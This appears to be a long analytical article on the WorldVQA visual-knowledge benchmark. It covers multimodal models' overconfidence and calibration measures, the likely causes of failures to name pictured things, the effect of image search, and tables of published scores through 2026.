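All five models were severely overconfident. Kimi K2.5 had the lowest ECE, mainly because it gave lower confidence ratings than Gemini 3 Pro while being about as accurate. With roughly 3,000 questions, the margin of error on the difference between two models' ECEs is about 2.5 points, so Kimi's 4.4-point lead over GPT-5.1 is probably real. The 1.7-point difference between GPT-5.1 and Gemini could be due to chance.

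ECE depends heavily on accuracy, so it isn't a pure measure of self-knowledge. Qwen Instruct's and Gemini's ratings seem to have averaged about 92% and 91%, so nearly all of the 25-point difference in their ECE comes from Qwen getting half as many questions right. GPT-5.1 was about as inaccurate as Qwen Instruct but had a much lower ECE, because its ratings averaged about 67%.

Gemini rated its confidence at 95% or more in over 85% of cases, but only 47.4% of its answers were right. At most, then, about 56% of the answers it rated that highly were right. At least 38% of all its answers were both wrong and rated at 95% or more, so a user who accepted only answers with these ratings would still have accepted over 70% of Gemini's mistakes.

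Zhou and colleagues report that GPT-5.1 was the only one of the five models to make real use of low ratings, and they call its estimates "more honest".

### What the slope seems to be

Moonshot says the ideal slope is 1. Kimi's release post describes the slope as measuring the "correlation and sensitivity" between accuracy and confidence, but neither the post nor the paper gives a formula.

Judging from the published figures, the slope seems to be close to average accuracy divided by average confidence. This division gives the exact published slope for Kimi K2.5, nearly the published slope for Qwen Instruct, and slightly too low a value for Gemini and GPT-5.1.

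The confidence prompt could explain the mismatch for GPT-5.1, because it asked for a best guess, while the model declined 16.3% of the questions in the main test. If the model guessed on those questions and got a fifth of them right, its accuracy would rise to about 27.8% and the ratio to 0.40, which matches the published slope. Gemini declined almost no questions, so this can't explain its mismatch. Moonshot may have calculated the ratio separately for each bin and averaged the results, which would fit its full name for the measure, "weighted average slope".

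This kind of ratio doesn't measure whether a model is more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones. A model that gives every answer 47% confidence and gets 47% right would have a perfect slope of 1.

In the worked example, the ratio is 50 / 89.75, or 0.56. If the model had got 8 of its 15 less confident answers right instead of 5, its accuracy at 60% confidence would be 53%, the same as at 95%, and the ratings would no longer carry any information about which answers were right. But the ratio would rise to 0.59, which looks like an improvement. If the inference about the formula is correct, both of Moonshot's measures describe how much too high the ratings are overall, not how well they separate right answers from wrong ones.

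### How the questions affect the result

Moonshot's selection of difficult questions makes models look more overconfident than they would on a random set of pictures. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers at 90% confidence and gets 900 right, so it is calibrated. If Moonshot discards 500 of the questions the model got right, because all five filter models could answer them, the model is left with 400 right answers out of 500, or 80%. It now looks 10 points overconfident, though its behavior hasn't changed.

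This effect probably accounts for only part of the measured gap. If Gemini was a filter model and Moonshot discarded 1,000 questions, putting them back would raise its accuracy to about 59%. If Gemini rated its confidence at 98% on those questions, its average confidence would be about 93% and its ECE would fall from 44 points to about 34.

Vague answers and wrong reference answers also add to the gap. A model that answers "flower" with 99% confidence has misjudged how specific the answer had to be, which is a different error from giving a wrong name with high confidence.

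Models are overconfident on other picture tests too. In *Seeing is Believing, but How Much?*, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2025) asked a range of models to reason step by step, answer and state their confidence. One of their tests was VisualSimpleQA, a set of factual questions about pictures that is separate from SimpleVQA and SimpleQA. The table shows some of their results, with ECE calculated only on the questions each model attempted.

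| Model | Accuracy on VisualSimpleQA (%) | ECE (points) |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 66.5 | 6.9 |
| o3 | 73.6 | 8.5 |
| o1 | 70.6 | 14.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 67.1 | 27.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 49.6 | 37.1 |
| Kimi-VL Instruct | 35.3 | 42.1 |
| Kimi-VL Thinking | 39.3 | 47.6 |

OpenAI's o4-mini and GPT-4.1 were about equally accurate, but GPT-4.1's ECE was four times as large. A model can therefore get a third of the questions wrong without being severely overconfident. Xuan and colleagues credit the good results of o3 and o4-mini to training that lets them work with the picture as they reason. They could test only those two models of this kind, both closed and both from OpenAI, so other differences in training could be responsible. The advantage also varied by subject. On MathVista, which tests mathematical reasoning with pictures, o4-mini had an ECE of 38.8 points.

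Reasoning in words alone seems to help much less. On WorldVQA, the expected calibration error of Qwen3-VL's Thinking version was only 4 points lower than that of its Instruct version, and on VisualSimpleQA, Kimi-VL's Thinking version did worse than its Instruct version.

### Where the overconfidence comes from

Zhou and colleagues suggest that two likely causes are too few examples of uncertainty in the training data and alignment methods that favor assertive answers. Alignment here means the later stage of training that shapes how a model responds to people. They didn't test either explanation, and they list how different reinforcement learning methods affect calibration as an open question. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding good answers.

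The second cause has a plausible mechanism. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) explains that people who rate answers often prefer confident, fluent ones. Companies use these ratings to train a reward model, which scores the main model's answers during reinforcement learning. The reward model picks up the raters' preference, so it scores a plausible invention higher than an admission of ignorance.

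Automatic grading that rewards guessing can have the same effect. OpenAI's paper on hallucinations found that nine of the ten widely used benchmarks it examined gave no credit for "I don't know".

The OpenAI paper also gives evidence on when the overconfidence appears. It reproduces an older chart of GPT-4's calibration on multiple-choice questions. Before reinforcement learning, the probabilities the model assigned to options A, B, C and D closely matched how often each was right. Afterward, they matched much less well.

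The first stage of training, in which the model learns to predict text, should produce good calibration. If the model's probabilities for likely statements were consistently too high, scaling them down would improve its predictions, so training tends to remove the error. A calibrated model will still invent answers about rare things. According to the paper, if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. A songbird's rarity in the training data can therefore explain why a model misnames it, but not why the model reports 95% confidence in the wrong name.

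The GPT-4 chart, however, measures the model's internal probabilities, while WorldVQA measures a rating that the model writes down. An experiment on written ratings had more mixed results. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model, on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of these paragraphs, so many questions lacked the evidence needed to answer them.

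When the model was rewarded only for right answers, its accuracy on HotpotQA rose from 39.7% to 63.0%, and its ECE fell from 53 to 37 points, largely because it was right more often. On six other sets of questions, its accuracy barely changed, but its ECE rose from 40 to 46 points. That increase supports the claim that rewarding only correctness makes models more overconfident. But the model's confidence ratings were already far too high before any reinforcement learning, so reinforcement learning can't be the only cause.

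Another likely cause, which Zhou and colleagues don't mention, is that multimodal models' confidence ratings respond too little to what is in the picture. *Linking Perception, Confidence and Accuracy in MLLMs* (2026) reports an experiment that added more and more noise to the parts of pictures containing the key evidence. Confidence stayed surprisingly stable even when the evidence was badly degraded. *MedQ-Deg* (2026) found the same pattern with medical images. As image quality fell, every model tested became less accurate and more overconfident.

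Xuan and colleagues tested this more directly by giving models the same problems as pictures and as text. Overall, Qwen2.5-VL-72B had an ECE of 43.1 points with pictures and 20.0 with text. In mathematics, the figures were 35.3 and 0.8. Models did worse on the picture versions but often still gave high confidence ratings. Training that favors assertive answers could contribute to this, but it doesn't by itself explain why the same model is so much better calibrated on text.

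### Other ways to measure confidence

Asking a model to state its confidence as a number is easy and works with any model, but there are several alternatives. One is to use the probability the model assigned to its answer as it wrote it. In *Instinct vs. Reflection*, Dang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared this probability with stated confidence for seven models on six multiple-choice picture benchmarks.

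On three of the general benchmarks, answer probability separated right answers from wrong ones better than stated confidence did for all seven models. On MMBench, one of the three, GPT-4o's AUROC was 0.91 with answer probability and 0.70 with stated confidence. The result reversed on MMMU-Pro, the hardest of the six benchmarks for most of the models. There, InternVL2.5-4B, a small open model, scored 0.32 with answer probability, which is worse than chance, and 0.78 with stated confidence. WorldVQA's questions are also hard, so answer probability might not help much on them.

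Studies disagree about which source is better calibrated. *Confidence Calibration for Multimodal LLMs* (2026), which covers questions about medical images, cites earlier findings that stated confidence is better calibrated. In Dang and colleagues' results, the source with the lower ECE varies by model and benchmark.

Answer probability is also harder to use with WorldVQA's format. A multiple-choice answer is a single letter, while a bird's name takes several tokens and may have several correct forms. A model that divides its probability between an English name and a scientific one could look unsure even if it is certain which bird it is. A model that reasons before answering can instead look sure when it is wrong. Damani and colleagues found that their model usually settled on an answer while reasoning, so the words in its final answer had a high probability whether or not they were right.

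The experiment compared several methods on the same questions. A probe is a simple formula that estimates the chance of a right answer from the numbers inside the model. The separate checker is a second language model trained to make the same estimate. The first four rows after the original model use the version trained with a reward for right answers only.

| Method | ECE on HotpotQA (points) | AUROC on HotpotQA | ECE on other tasks (points) |
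|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, stated confidence | 53 | 0.54 | 40 |
| Stated confidence | 37 | 0.50 | 46 |
| Answer probability | 36 | 0.72 | 42 |
| Probe | 10 | 0.55 | 38 |
| Separate checker | 7 | 0.66 | 24 |
| Model trained to state its confidence accurately | 3 | 0.69 | 21 |

Answer probability had the highest AUROC on HotpotQA but a poor ECE. It ranked the answers fairly well but rated nearly all of them too high. The probe had a low ECE but hardly separated right answers from wrong ones, much like the model that always outputs 47%. It also became badly calibrated on other tasks, so internal signals are not necessarily better than a written rating.

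Researchers can also ask a model the same question many times and treat the share of matching answers as its confidence. Scale AI, a company that evaluates models, notes that this measure was better calibrated than stated confidence when Wei and colleagues tried it on SimpleQA, but that it is too expensive for long reasoning problems. It would cost less on WorldVQA because the answers are short. Asking each of the 3,000 questions 20 times would take 60,000 answers per model. The method fails when a model makes the same mistake every time, as it might if it confuses two kinds of bird.

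Researchers can also correct ratings after the fact. Dang and colleagues combined answer probability, stated confidence and the agreement between them, using questions with known answers to learn how much weight to give each. They then shifted all the scores so that their average matched the model's accuracy. On MMStar, another of the benchmarks, this reduced GPT-4o's ECE to 7.7 points, compared with 21.7 for stated confidence and 28.4 for answer probability. The combined score's AUROC was 0.73, slightly below the 0.74 for answer probability alone.

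The correction therefore made the ratings more realistic on average but no more useful for finding mistakes. A company using Gemini to label photographs could make a similar correction using a few hundred answers it had already checked. It could then treat a 95% rating as roughly a 50% chance that the label is right, but it would still need another way to find the wrong labels.

### Training models to rate themselves better

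The model in the last row of the table learned from a reward that depends on both its answer and its confidence rating. Damani and colleagues gave 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, then subtracted the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated confidence and that score of 1 or 0. If *q* is the stated confidence as a fraction, a right answer earns 1 − (1 − *q*)² and a wrong one loses *q*².

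If the answer has a probability *p* of being right, the expected reward simplifies to

2*pq* − *q*²

The expected reward is highest when *q* equals *p*, so the model scores best by stating its true chance of being right. If that chance is 30%, a rating of 95% loses 0.33 points on average, while a rating of 30% gains 0.09. The expected reward for an accurate rating is *p*², which grows with *p*, so the model gains nothing by deliberately giving a wrong answer and rating it at zero.

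On HotpotQA, this training reduced ECE to 3 points, and accuracy was less than a point lower than for the model rewarded only for right answers. On other tasks, ECE fell by about half, to 21 points, which is still substantial. These tests used text questions and a small model.

Xiao, Xu and Gan (2026) adapted the method to pictures in *VL-Calibration*. Their model rates its confidence in what it sees and in its reasoning separately, and a formula combines the two ratings so that the lower one counts most. The training pictures had no labels showing whether the model's descriptions were right, so the researchers estimated this indirectly by hiding 80% of each picture and measuring how much the model's predictions changed. Visual confidence should be high if the description depends strongly on the picture and the model's predictions aren't spread across many different words.

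This reduced the average ECE of a small Qwen3-VL model across 13 benchmarks from 42.1 to 9.8 points. Much of the drop probably came from better answers, since accuracy rose by 21 points, which alone would narrow the gap between confidence and accuracy. But AUROC also rose, from 0.52 to 0.76, so the new ratings were much better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Most of the benchmarks involve mathematics, diagrams or academic problems, so the gains might not carry over to naming birds and temples.

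A later study, *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026), raises doubts about what such a model has learned. The researchers tested models trained with Xiao and colleagues' method, hiding a model's written description and reasoning from it just before it gave its rating. The ratings of the two calibrated models rose slightly, by 1.2 and 1.8 points on average, although hiding the reasoning had lowered the ratings of the original models. When the researchers inserted an error into the description, the reasoning or the answer, the ratings fell by only about 5 to 7 points on average. The smaller calibrated model often wrote phrases like "let me recheck", but its confidence didn't consistently fall afterward.

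Yang and colleagues suggest that a model can reach a low ECE by learning how often it is right on each kind of question, without checking each answer. On WorldVQA, a model might learn that it recognizes most airline logos but few songbirds, then give every logo answer 80% confidence and every songbird answer 20%. Those ratings would help a user decide to distrust the model's songbird names in general, but not find the one in five that was correct.

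Calibration can improve somewhat without training. Xuan and colleagues had Qwen2.5-VL-72B describe a picture and rate its confidence in the description before it attempted the question. On problems they presented both as pictures and as text, this reduced ECE with pictures from 43.1 to 36.5 points and raised accuracy by about 3 points. The gain is modest, but it shows that results depend on the prompt. Scale AI likewise found that a different prompt changed o3's calibration on a set of school mathematics problems. Moonshot published results for only one prompt, and another might have changed the five models' scores or even their ranking.

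These studies don't show whether the leading models of late 2026 are better calibrated. Most of the 2026 experiments used small open models, and the good results for o3 and o4-mini come from easier questions than WorldVQA's. Anyone with access to a newer model could repeat Moonshot's test using the published prompt and the 3,000 public questions. Reporting AUROC alongside ECE would show whether the model's confidence scores had become better at separating right answers from wrong ones or were only lower overall.

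## Finding out why a model fails to name what it sees

Suppose a model is given Moonshot's photograph of a Chestnut Shortwing and answers "robin". The vision encoder may have missed the details that distinguish the two birds, so the language model never received them. The encoder may have captured the details, but the model may never have learned that the Chestnut Shortwing exists. Or the model may have learned facts about the bird from text, such as where it lives, but never connected its name with its appearance.

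A developer would fix these failures in different ways. A better encoder or a sharper picture would help a model that misses details, while a model that knows the bird only from text needs captioned photographs of it. WorldVQA marks the answer wrong in every case and doesn't show the cause.

Two more tests on the same bird would narrow down the cause. One is to ask the model about the Chestnut Shortwing by name, without a picture. The other is to train a probe, here a simple classifier, on the encoder's output and check whether it can tell the bird from similar species.

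| Cause of the failure | Questions about the bird by name | Probe of the encoder |
|---|---|---|
| The encoder misses the details | Can be right | Fails |
| The model never learned about the bird | Wrong | Can succeed |
| The model knows the bird only from text | Right | Succeeds |

Real failures won't always fit one row, because a bird that rarely appears in captioned photographs is usually rare in other text too.

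Zhou and colleagues write that models do much worse in Nature and Culture than on "text-only equivalents". If so, the problem would probably be in the encoder or in the link between names and appearances. But they report no text-only test, and "What bird is in the picture?" has no obvious equivalent without the picture. A researcher could describe the bird's plumage in words and ask for its name, which would test whether the model can get from features to a name when it doesn't have to see them. Or the researcher could give the name and ask for facts about the bird, which would test whether the model knows the bird at all.

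### Supplying the name

The SimpleVQA experiment by Cheng and colleagues came close to this. It tested models on naming alone and then gave them the name. GPT-4o and InternVL2.5-78B, an open model, both named about 56% of the things shown. Supplying the name raised GPT-4o's score on the original questions from 56.2% to 61.7% and InternVL's from 55.4% to 70.0%. Two models can therefore be equally good at naming things but differ in how much they know about those things.

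The researchers also gave the names to language models that never saw the pictures. OpenAI's o1-preview answered 62.7% of the questions correctly this way, about the same as GPT-4o with both the name and the picture. Without the name or the picture, o1-preview answered 3.7% of the full SimpleVQA set correctly. So for most of these questions, the picture mainly serves to identify the subject.

Naming and factual knowledge also seem to be correlated. If they were unrelated in GPT-4o, it would have correctly answered about 35% (0.569 × 0.617) of the original questions, rather than 56.2%. Some of its correct answers may have been guesses that didn't require the name, but more likely GPT-4o mostly knows facts about the same famous things it can recognize.

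A model can get a naming question wrong because its training didn't cover what the image shows, so Cheng and colleagues go too far in attributing a wrong answer to poor understanding of the image. Since WorldVQA consists almost entirely of naming questions, their experiment can't explain why models fail on it without further tests.

*Lost in Perception* (2026) applies similar reasoning to physics and geometry problems. It gives a model the correct visual information for problems the model got wrong from the picture, then measures how many it solves. Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 61% of the physics problems it had failed, while the other four models solved between 7% and 19% of theirs. Most of Gemini's failures therefore came from misreading the picture, and most of the others' came from weak physics or reasoning. Two models might likewise fail to name the same songbird in WorldVQA for different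 reasons, and giving both a written description of its plumage would be a reasonable way to find out.

### The same question in words and in pictures

Another approach is to ask a model the same factual question about an entity, either naming the entity or showing a picture of it. Cohen, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) did this in *Performance Gap in Entity Knowledge Extraction Across Modalities in Vision Language Models*. When they showed the entity instead of naming it, accuracy fell by as much as 18% for some models. Their dataset, PopVQA, tests recognition separately, so researchers can tell a failure to recognize the entity from a failure to recall the fact.

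Mousavi, Moiola and colleagues (2026), in *V-DyKnow*, repeated the comparison with newer models and facts that change over time. The 139 facts concern countries, athletes and organizations. For example, they asked "Who is the CEO of Apple?" and then asked the same question about "this company" while showing Apple's logo. They also asked each model to name what was in the picture. They asked every question in three wordings and counted the best answer.

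Many models gave outdated answers, such as the name of a former CEO. An outdated answer still shows that the model identified the right company, so the table counts both correct and outdated answers as "relevant".

| Model | Relevant answers, entity named (%) | Relevant answers, entity pictured (%) | Entity recognized (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 82 | 44 | 69 |
| Qwen2-VL | 80 | 66 | 91 |
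| Qwen2.5-VL | 79 | 70 | 87 |
| InternVL3.5 | 69 | 47 | 58 |
| GPT-4.1 | 91 | 89 | 83 |
| GPT-5.1 | 90 | 90 | 75 |

The four open models are small, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and all did worse with pictures than with names. The two OpenAI models did almost as well with pictures. Counting only up-to-date answers, GPT-5.1 got 76% right with names and 75% with pictures.

Mousavi and colleagues conclude that pictures make factual recall worse even when a model recognizes what they show. The published averages support this for some models. If recognition were the only obstacle, LLaVA-1.5 should have given relevant answers to about 57% (0.82 × 0.69) of the picture questions, but it did so for only 44%. Qwen2-VL also fell short, by about 7 percentage points, but Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3.5 did at least as well as predicted. This check is rough because it assumes that a model knows as much about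 the things it can't recognize as about those it can.

GPT-5.1 named only 75% of the entities but gave relevant answers to 90% of the picture questions, so it must have recognized some things that it failed to name. It may have refused to identify athletes from their portraits, or given names in a form that the graders didn't accept. Either could also lower a model's WorldVQA score even if the model knew the answer.

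GPT-5.1 closed the gap between words and pictures for flags, star athletes and corporate logos, which are among the most photographed things in the world. The gap could be much wider for songbirds and temples, and the model got 24.5% on WorldVQA.

Training a language model on pictures can also make it worse at recalling what it already knew. When the questions named their subject, InternVL3.5 answered 40% of them with up-to-date facts, compared with 51% for the language model it was built from. For Qwen2.5-VL, the figures were 39% and 44%. A model that seems never to have learned about something may therefore have learned it and then lost access to it.

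### Why pictures may arrive too late

Cohen and colleagues also looked inside the models to explain the gap. A language model passes its tokens through a series of layers, each adjusting the numbers that represent them. They found that useful information moves from the picture to the words of the question only in the deeper layers, which leaves few layers for further processing.

Some questions take two steps, such as identifying a company from its logo and then recalling its CEO. If the question gives the company's name in writing, the model can identify the company early and use the following layers to recall the CEO. If the question shows the logo instead, the model may not identify the company until after the layers that do most of the recall.

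A small experiment supports the idea that models use pictures in their late layers. In *Process then Retrieve*, Shanbhag, Mandala and colleagues (November 2026) took PaliGemma-3B, a small multimodal model with 18 layers, and replaced the picture's representation in layers 15–17 with the one from layers 2–4. The model's predictions barely changed, with an average shift of 0.20 on a standard measure called KL divergence. Doing the same with the text produced a shift of 34.23. The middle layers had evidently changed the picture's representation very little compared with the text's.

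The researchers then switched off the attention heads that drew most on the picture. (An attention head is a component that passes information between tokens.) The model more often named a common category instead of the specific thing shown, much like the "flower" answers on WorldVQA. But its accuracy on questions rose from 68% to 72% with 5 or 10 heads switched off, and returned to 68% with 20. The experiment doesn't establish that weak attention to the picture causes vague answers. The model also has only 3 billion parameters, so it may not work like the leading models.

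Late processing is also a better explanation for failures on SimpleVQA than for failures on WorldVQA. Naming a bird takes one step, so the model doesn't need spare layers to recall a further fact. It still has to get from the bird's features to its name, and most of the evidence on that step comes from studies of encoders.

### What the encoder passes on

In *Why are Visually-Grounded Language Models Bad at Image Classification?*, Zhang and colleagues (2024) investigated why multimodal models such as GPT-4V and LLaVA did much worse on ImageNet than CLIP, an older system that chooses from a list of names. The result was puzzling because many multimodal models use CLIP as their encoder, so they start with the same information about the picture and add a far larger language model.

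The researchers found that the multimodal models still contained the information needed to classify the pictures, but could turn it into names only if they had trained on enough examples. Their accuracy on a category closely tracked how often it appeared in training, and with enough data they matched the best classifiers. For ImageNet's categories, the encoder therefore captured enough information, but the models had too little training in linking it to the right names. This fits the link between rarity and difficulty in WorldVQA.

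*VLMs have Tunnel Vision* (2025) cites research suggesting that trouble with simpler tasks involving basic shapes may also come from the language model, even when the encoder represents the picture adequately.

These results may not extend to WorldVQA's hardest pictures. An encoder that separates ImageNet's categories could still produce nearly identical numbers for two species of small brown songbird. A researcher could test this with a probe, but training one takes many labeled photographs of each species, and WorldVQA has only one picture per question. The researcher would have to collect the rest and run them through each model's encoder, and outsiders don't have access to the encoders of closed models.

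There is good evidence that models miss small details. *Learning to Look Beyond Screens* (2026) tested a version of Qwen3.8-27B that can crop part of a picture and look again. On a set of perception questions, the model got 52.2% right with crops at their original size and 59.7% with the same crops enlarged up to four times in each direction. Enlarging a crop spreads the object over more of the equal-sized patches that the encoder processes, so the encoder can represent it in more detail even though the larger crop contains no new information.

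The comparison isn't perfectly even, because the researchers reused answers from the model's original run for the enlarged crops, while for the others they edited the record of that run and asked the model again. But a gain of more than 7 points suggests that some wrong answers come from how the model takes in the picture. WorldVQA's smallest images may cause the same problem, although enlarging them can't add detail that the file lacks.

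Newer models are better at seeing fine detail. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 40% on the basic recognition questions in the fine-grained part of *HumanSightBench* (2026), a test of visual perception, and the newer GPT-6 Astra scored 76%. These scores don't show whether OpenAI improved the encoder or the language model's use of it.

### Comparing seeing, naming and reasoning

If seeing and naming are separate abilities, some models should be good at one and not the other. *Kimi K3*, Moonshot's page for the model of that name, gives scores that allow a first comparison. They cover five models on WorldVQA's ForceAnswer variant, MMMU-Pro, and a test called PerceptionBench.

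For *PerceptionBench*, another Moonshot benchmark, Lin, Xie and colleagues (2026) looked for the earliest mistake in leading models' answers to 42 existing benchmarks. They sorted the perception mistakes into ten skills, such as counting, judging depth and locating objects, then wrote 3,000 questions that each test one skill. The difficulty is meant to come from seeing, not from knowledge or reasoning. None of the 16 models they tested reached 60%.

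The clearest contrast on Moonshot's page is between OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5:

| Test | Mainly measures | GPT-5.6 Sol (%) | Claude Fable 5 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PerceptionBench | Seeing | 59.7 | 57.2 |
| WorldVQA ForceAnswer | Naming | 41.8 | 56.7 |
| MMMU-Pro, without tools | Reasoning and subject knowledge | 83.0 | 81.2 |

GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 are roughly level at seeing, since Sol's lead on PerceptionBench is about the size of the margin of error. They are also close on MMMU-Pro. But Fable 5 leads by almost 15 points at naming, which would be hard to explain if naming depended only on perception and general ability. The simplest explanation is that Fable 5 has learned to link more things to their names.

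PerceptionBench's fine-grained recognition questions are the closest match to WorldVQA. *Learning to Look Beyond Screens* reproduces leaderboard figures in which GPT-5.6 Sol scored 55.9% on these questions and Fable 5 scored 51.6%. PerceptionBench has only about 300 questions per skill, so the gap could be chance, but there is no sign that Fable 5's advantage in naming comes from sharper vision.

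One pair of models can be an exception, so it helps to look at all five. Their naming and seeing scores have a correlation of 0.45, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. The correlation with MMMU-Pro is 0.22 for naming and 0.95 for seeing. Taken at face value, these figures suggest that seeing and reasoning go together, while naming is somewhat separate.

Five models are far too few to establish this. The 95% confidence interval for the correlation between naming and seeing runs from about −0.7 to 0.95, which covers most of the possible range. Leaving out Claude Opus 4.8 lowers the correlation from 0.45 to 0.10. Even with all 16 models that Lin and colleagues tested, a correlation of 0.45 would have an interval from about −0.1 to 0.8. The five models also aren't independent examples, because two are from OpenAI and two from Anthropic.

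Moonshot wrote both WorldVQA and PerceptionBench. It built PerceptionBench from leading models' mistakes, so if more of the mistakes came from one company's models, the test would include more of what those models find hard. Moonshot's page calls PerceptionBench an in-house test, but other researchers have since begun to use it, which makes independent checks easier.

A stronger test would change one ability and measure the other. *Learning to Look Beyond Screens* reports half of such an experiment. Its researchers trained Qwen3.8-27B to find buttons and other targets in screenshots, zooming in where needed. The model's PerceptionBench score rose from 46.6% to 59.7%, and its fine-grained recognition score from 43.4% to 57.6%. The training taught the model to inspect pictures but didn't teach it the names of things such as birds. Running WorldVQA before and after the training would show how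 much the improvement in vision helps with naming.

Zhang and colleagues did the reverse by teaching a multimodal model to name more things. Its score rose by 11.8% on ImageWikiQA, a new set of questions that require both recognizing an object and knowing something about it. This is the most direct evidence that better naming helps with other tasks. But every ImageWikiQA question depends on naming, so the result doesn't show whether a model would also get better at counting, reading charts or using a computer, which Zhou and colleagues also left open.

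### What happens when models can look things up

If models fail mainly because they lack knowledge, letting them search should help a great deal. *Step 3.7 Flash* (2026), from the Chinese AI company StepFun, reports WorldVQA scores for four models with a visual search tool, which looks up a picture on the web. StepFun ran the three rival models itself.

| Model, with image search | WorldVQA (%) | SimpleVQA (%) |
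|---|---|---|
| Step 3.7 Flash | 58.10 | 79.16 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 55.98 | 78.24 |
| GPT-5.5 | 54.58 | 79.11 |
| GLM 5V Turbo | 47.81 | 78.20 |

Step 3.7 Flash has about 200 billion parameters, a fifth as many as Kimi K2.6. StepFun says it chose to improve the model's use of search instead of trying to store everything in its weights. The scores suggest that this can work, since a much smaller model matched or slightly beat a larger one. StepFun gives no WorldVQA results without search, so it's unclear how much of each score comes from it.

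The nearest comparison is for GPT-5.5, which scored 38.5% without tools on Moonshot's ForceAnswer variant, 16 points below its score with StepFun's search. If the two scores were directly comparable, search would have corrected about a quarter of GPT-5.5's mistakes. But the two companies used different versions of the test and perhaps different settings, so the real effect could be larger or smaller. Running one model on the same questions with and without search would measure the effect directly.

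All four models still got more than 40% of the questions wrong. StepFun doesn't analyze these errors, but the way Moonshot built the test suggests several causes. Because Moonshot replaced widely copied pictures with video frames, a search tool is less likely to find the same picture with its caption. It may return similar-looking things instead, so a search for a songbird might bring up several kinds of small brown bird. The model then has to tell them apart by small details, which it may have been unable to do in the first place.

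If a model can choose whether to search, overconfidence may also keep it from searching when it should. For example, it may answer "robin" with high confidence and not check. Search can't fix wrong reference answers either, since a model that found the correct name would be marked wrong.

Mousavi and colleagues separated two steps in looking something up: finding the right document and getting the answer from it. They took facts on which two older models had given outdated answers and supplied the models with documents. With the document that contained the answer, Qwen2-VL corrected 93% of its mistakes and LLaVA-1.5 corrected 85%. With documents that a search system had chosen, the figures were 80% and 74%. So most of the errors Qwen2-VL still made with the search system's documents came from poor search results, but both models sometimes answered wrongly even with the right document. These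 questions were about facts such as a country's prime minister, and picking out a bird from search results is probably harder.

*FIKA-Bench* tests whether models can identify 311 unfamiliar things, with search allowed and evidence available for every answer. Kimi K2.6 came first with 25.1% under the benchmark's strict scoring, less than half its WorldVQA score with search. The two tests have different questions and grading, but the low scores show that naming a subject can be hard even with search when the subject is obscure enough.

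### Whether newly learned names last

Developers can also train a model on what it doesn't know. The best test of whether this works uses subjects too recent for the model to have learned. *Seeking and Updating with Live Visual Knowledge* (2025) introduced LiveVQA, a set of questions about pictures from recent news, videos and academic papers. The basic questions require the model to recognize a place, person or event, and the harder ones require further details. Because the pictures are newer than the model's training data, a failure to recognize an event is much more likely to come from missing knowledge than from a weak encoder.

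*Worldwide LiveVQA* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) extended this to ten languages, with 873,000 questions about material from August to December 2025. Without search, the 15 models tested did little better than random guessing. With search, models were nearly twice as accurate in English as in the other languages, so a search tool could help more with WorldVQA's English questions than with its Chinese ones.

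The researchers then trained models on the new material. The models recalled more of it afterward, but they often failed when the researchers reworded the question or rotated or flipped the picture. A model that can't name a temple once its photograph is flipped has learned something closer to a link between one picture and one answer.

The wording of a question also affects models' answers about pictures in ordinary use. Across the three wordings in Mousavi and colleagues' test, Qwen2-VL gave the same type of answer (correct, outdated or irrelevant) 79% of the time when the question named the entity, but 46% when it used a picture instead. GPT-5.1 was much more consistent, at 90% and 84%.

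WorldVQA asks about each picture once, in one wording, so its scores don't show how stable a model's knowledge is. Anyone could check by flipping the public pictures, rewording the questions and running the test again. Logos would have to stay unflipped, because flipping reverses their lettering and changes the design. Comparing the new scores with the originals would also help detect models that have trained on the public questions, because a model that had memorized the answers should lose more points than one that recognizes what the pictures show.

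## Comparing scores published since the launch

No model in Moonshot's launch results got half of WorldVQA's questions right. In late April 2026, ByteDance reported the first score above 50%, which was 50.2% for an updated version of its Seed2.0 Lite model. The highest published score on the standard test without tools is 53.0%, for ByteDance's Seed2.1 Pro. The highest on any version without tools is 56.7%, for Claude Fable 5 on ForceAnswer, Moonshot's variant of the test.

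The table lists the later scores by date. ByteDance's come from the Seed2.0 model card and its product pages for *Seed2.0* and *Seed2.1*. Moonshot's come from its *Kimi K3* page. The last two come from an academic study, *Find the Clue, Not the Scene* (Min, Kim and colleagues, 2026), which tested two small Alibaba models. None of these models appears to have used tools such as image search. StepFun reported scores of up to 58.1% with such tools.

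| Date (2026) | Model | Score (%) | Tested by | Version of the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | Seed2.0 Pro | 49.9 | ByteDance | Standard |
| February | Seed2.0 Mini | 47.6 | ByteDance | Standard |
| February | Seed2.0 Lite | 44.0 | ByteDance | Standard |
| April | Seed2.0 Lite, updated | 50.2 | ByteDance | Standard |
| April | Gemini 3 Flash | 46.5 | ByteDance | Standard |
| April | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.4 | ByteDance | Standard |
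| April | GPT-5.4 | 30.2 | ByteDance | Standard |
| June | Seed2.1 Pro | 53.0 | ByteDance | Standard |
| June | Seed2.1 Turbo | 48.6 | ByteDance | Standard |
| June | Claude Opus 4.7 | 35.9 | ByteDance | Standard |
| June | GPT-5.5 | 34.6 | ByteDance | Standard |
| July | Claude Fable 5 | 56.7 | Moonshot | ForceAnswer |
| July | Kimi K3 | 51.0 | Moonshot | ForceAnswer |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 41.8 | Moonshot | ForceAnswer |
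| July | Claude Opus 4.8 | 39.1 | Moonshot | ForceAnswer |
| July | GPT-5.5 | 38.5 | Moonshot | ForceAnswer |
| November | Qwen3.5-9B | 20.5 | Min and colleagues | English questions only |
| November | Qwen3.5-4B | 17.5 | Min and colleagues | English questions only |

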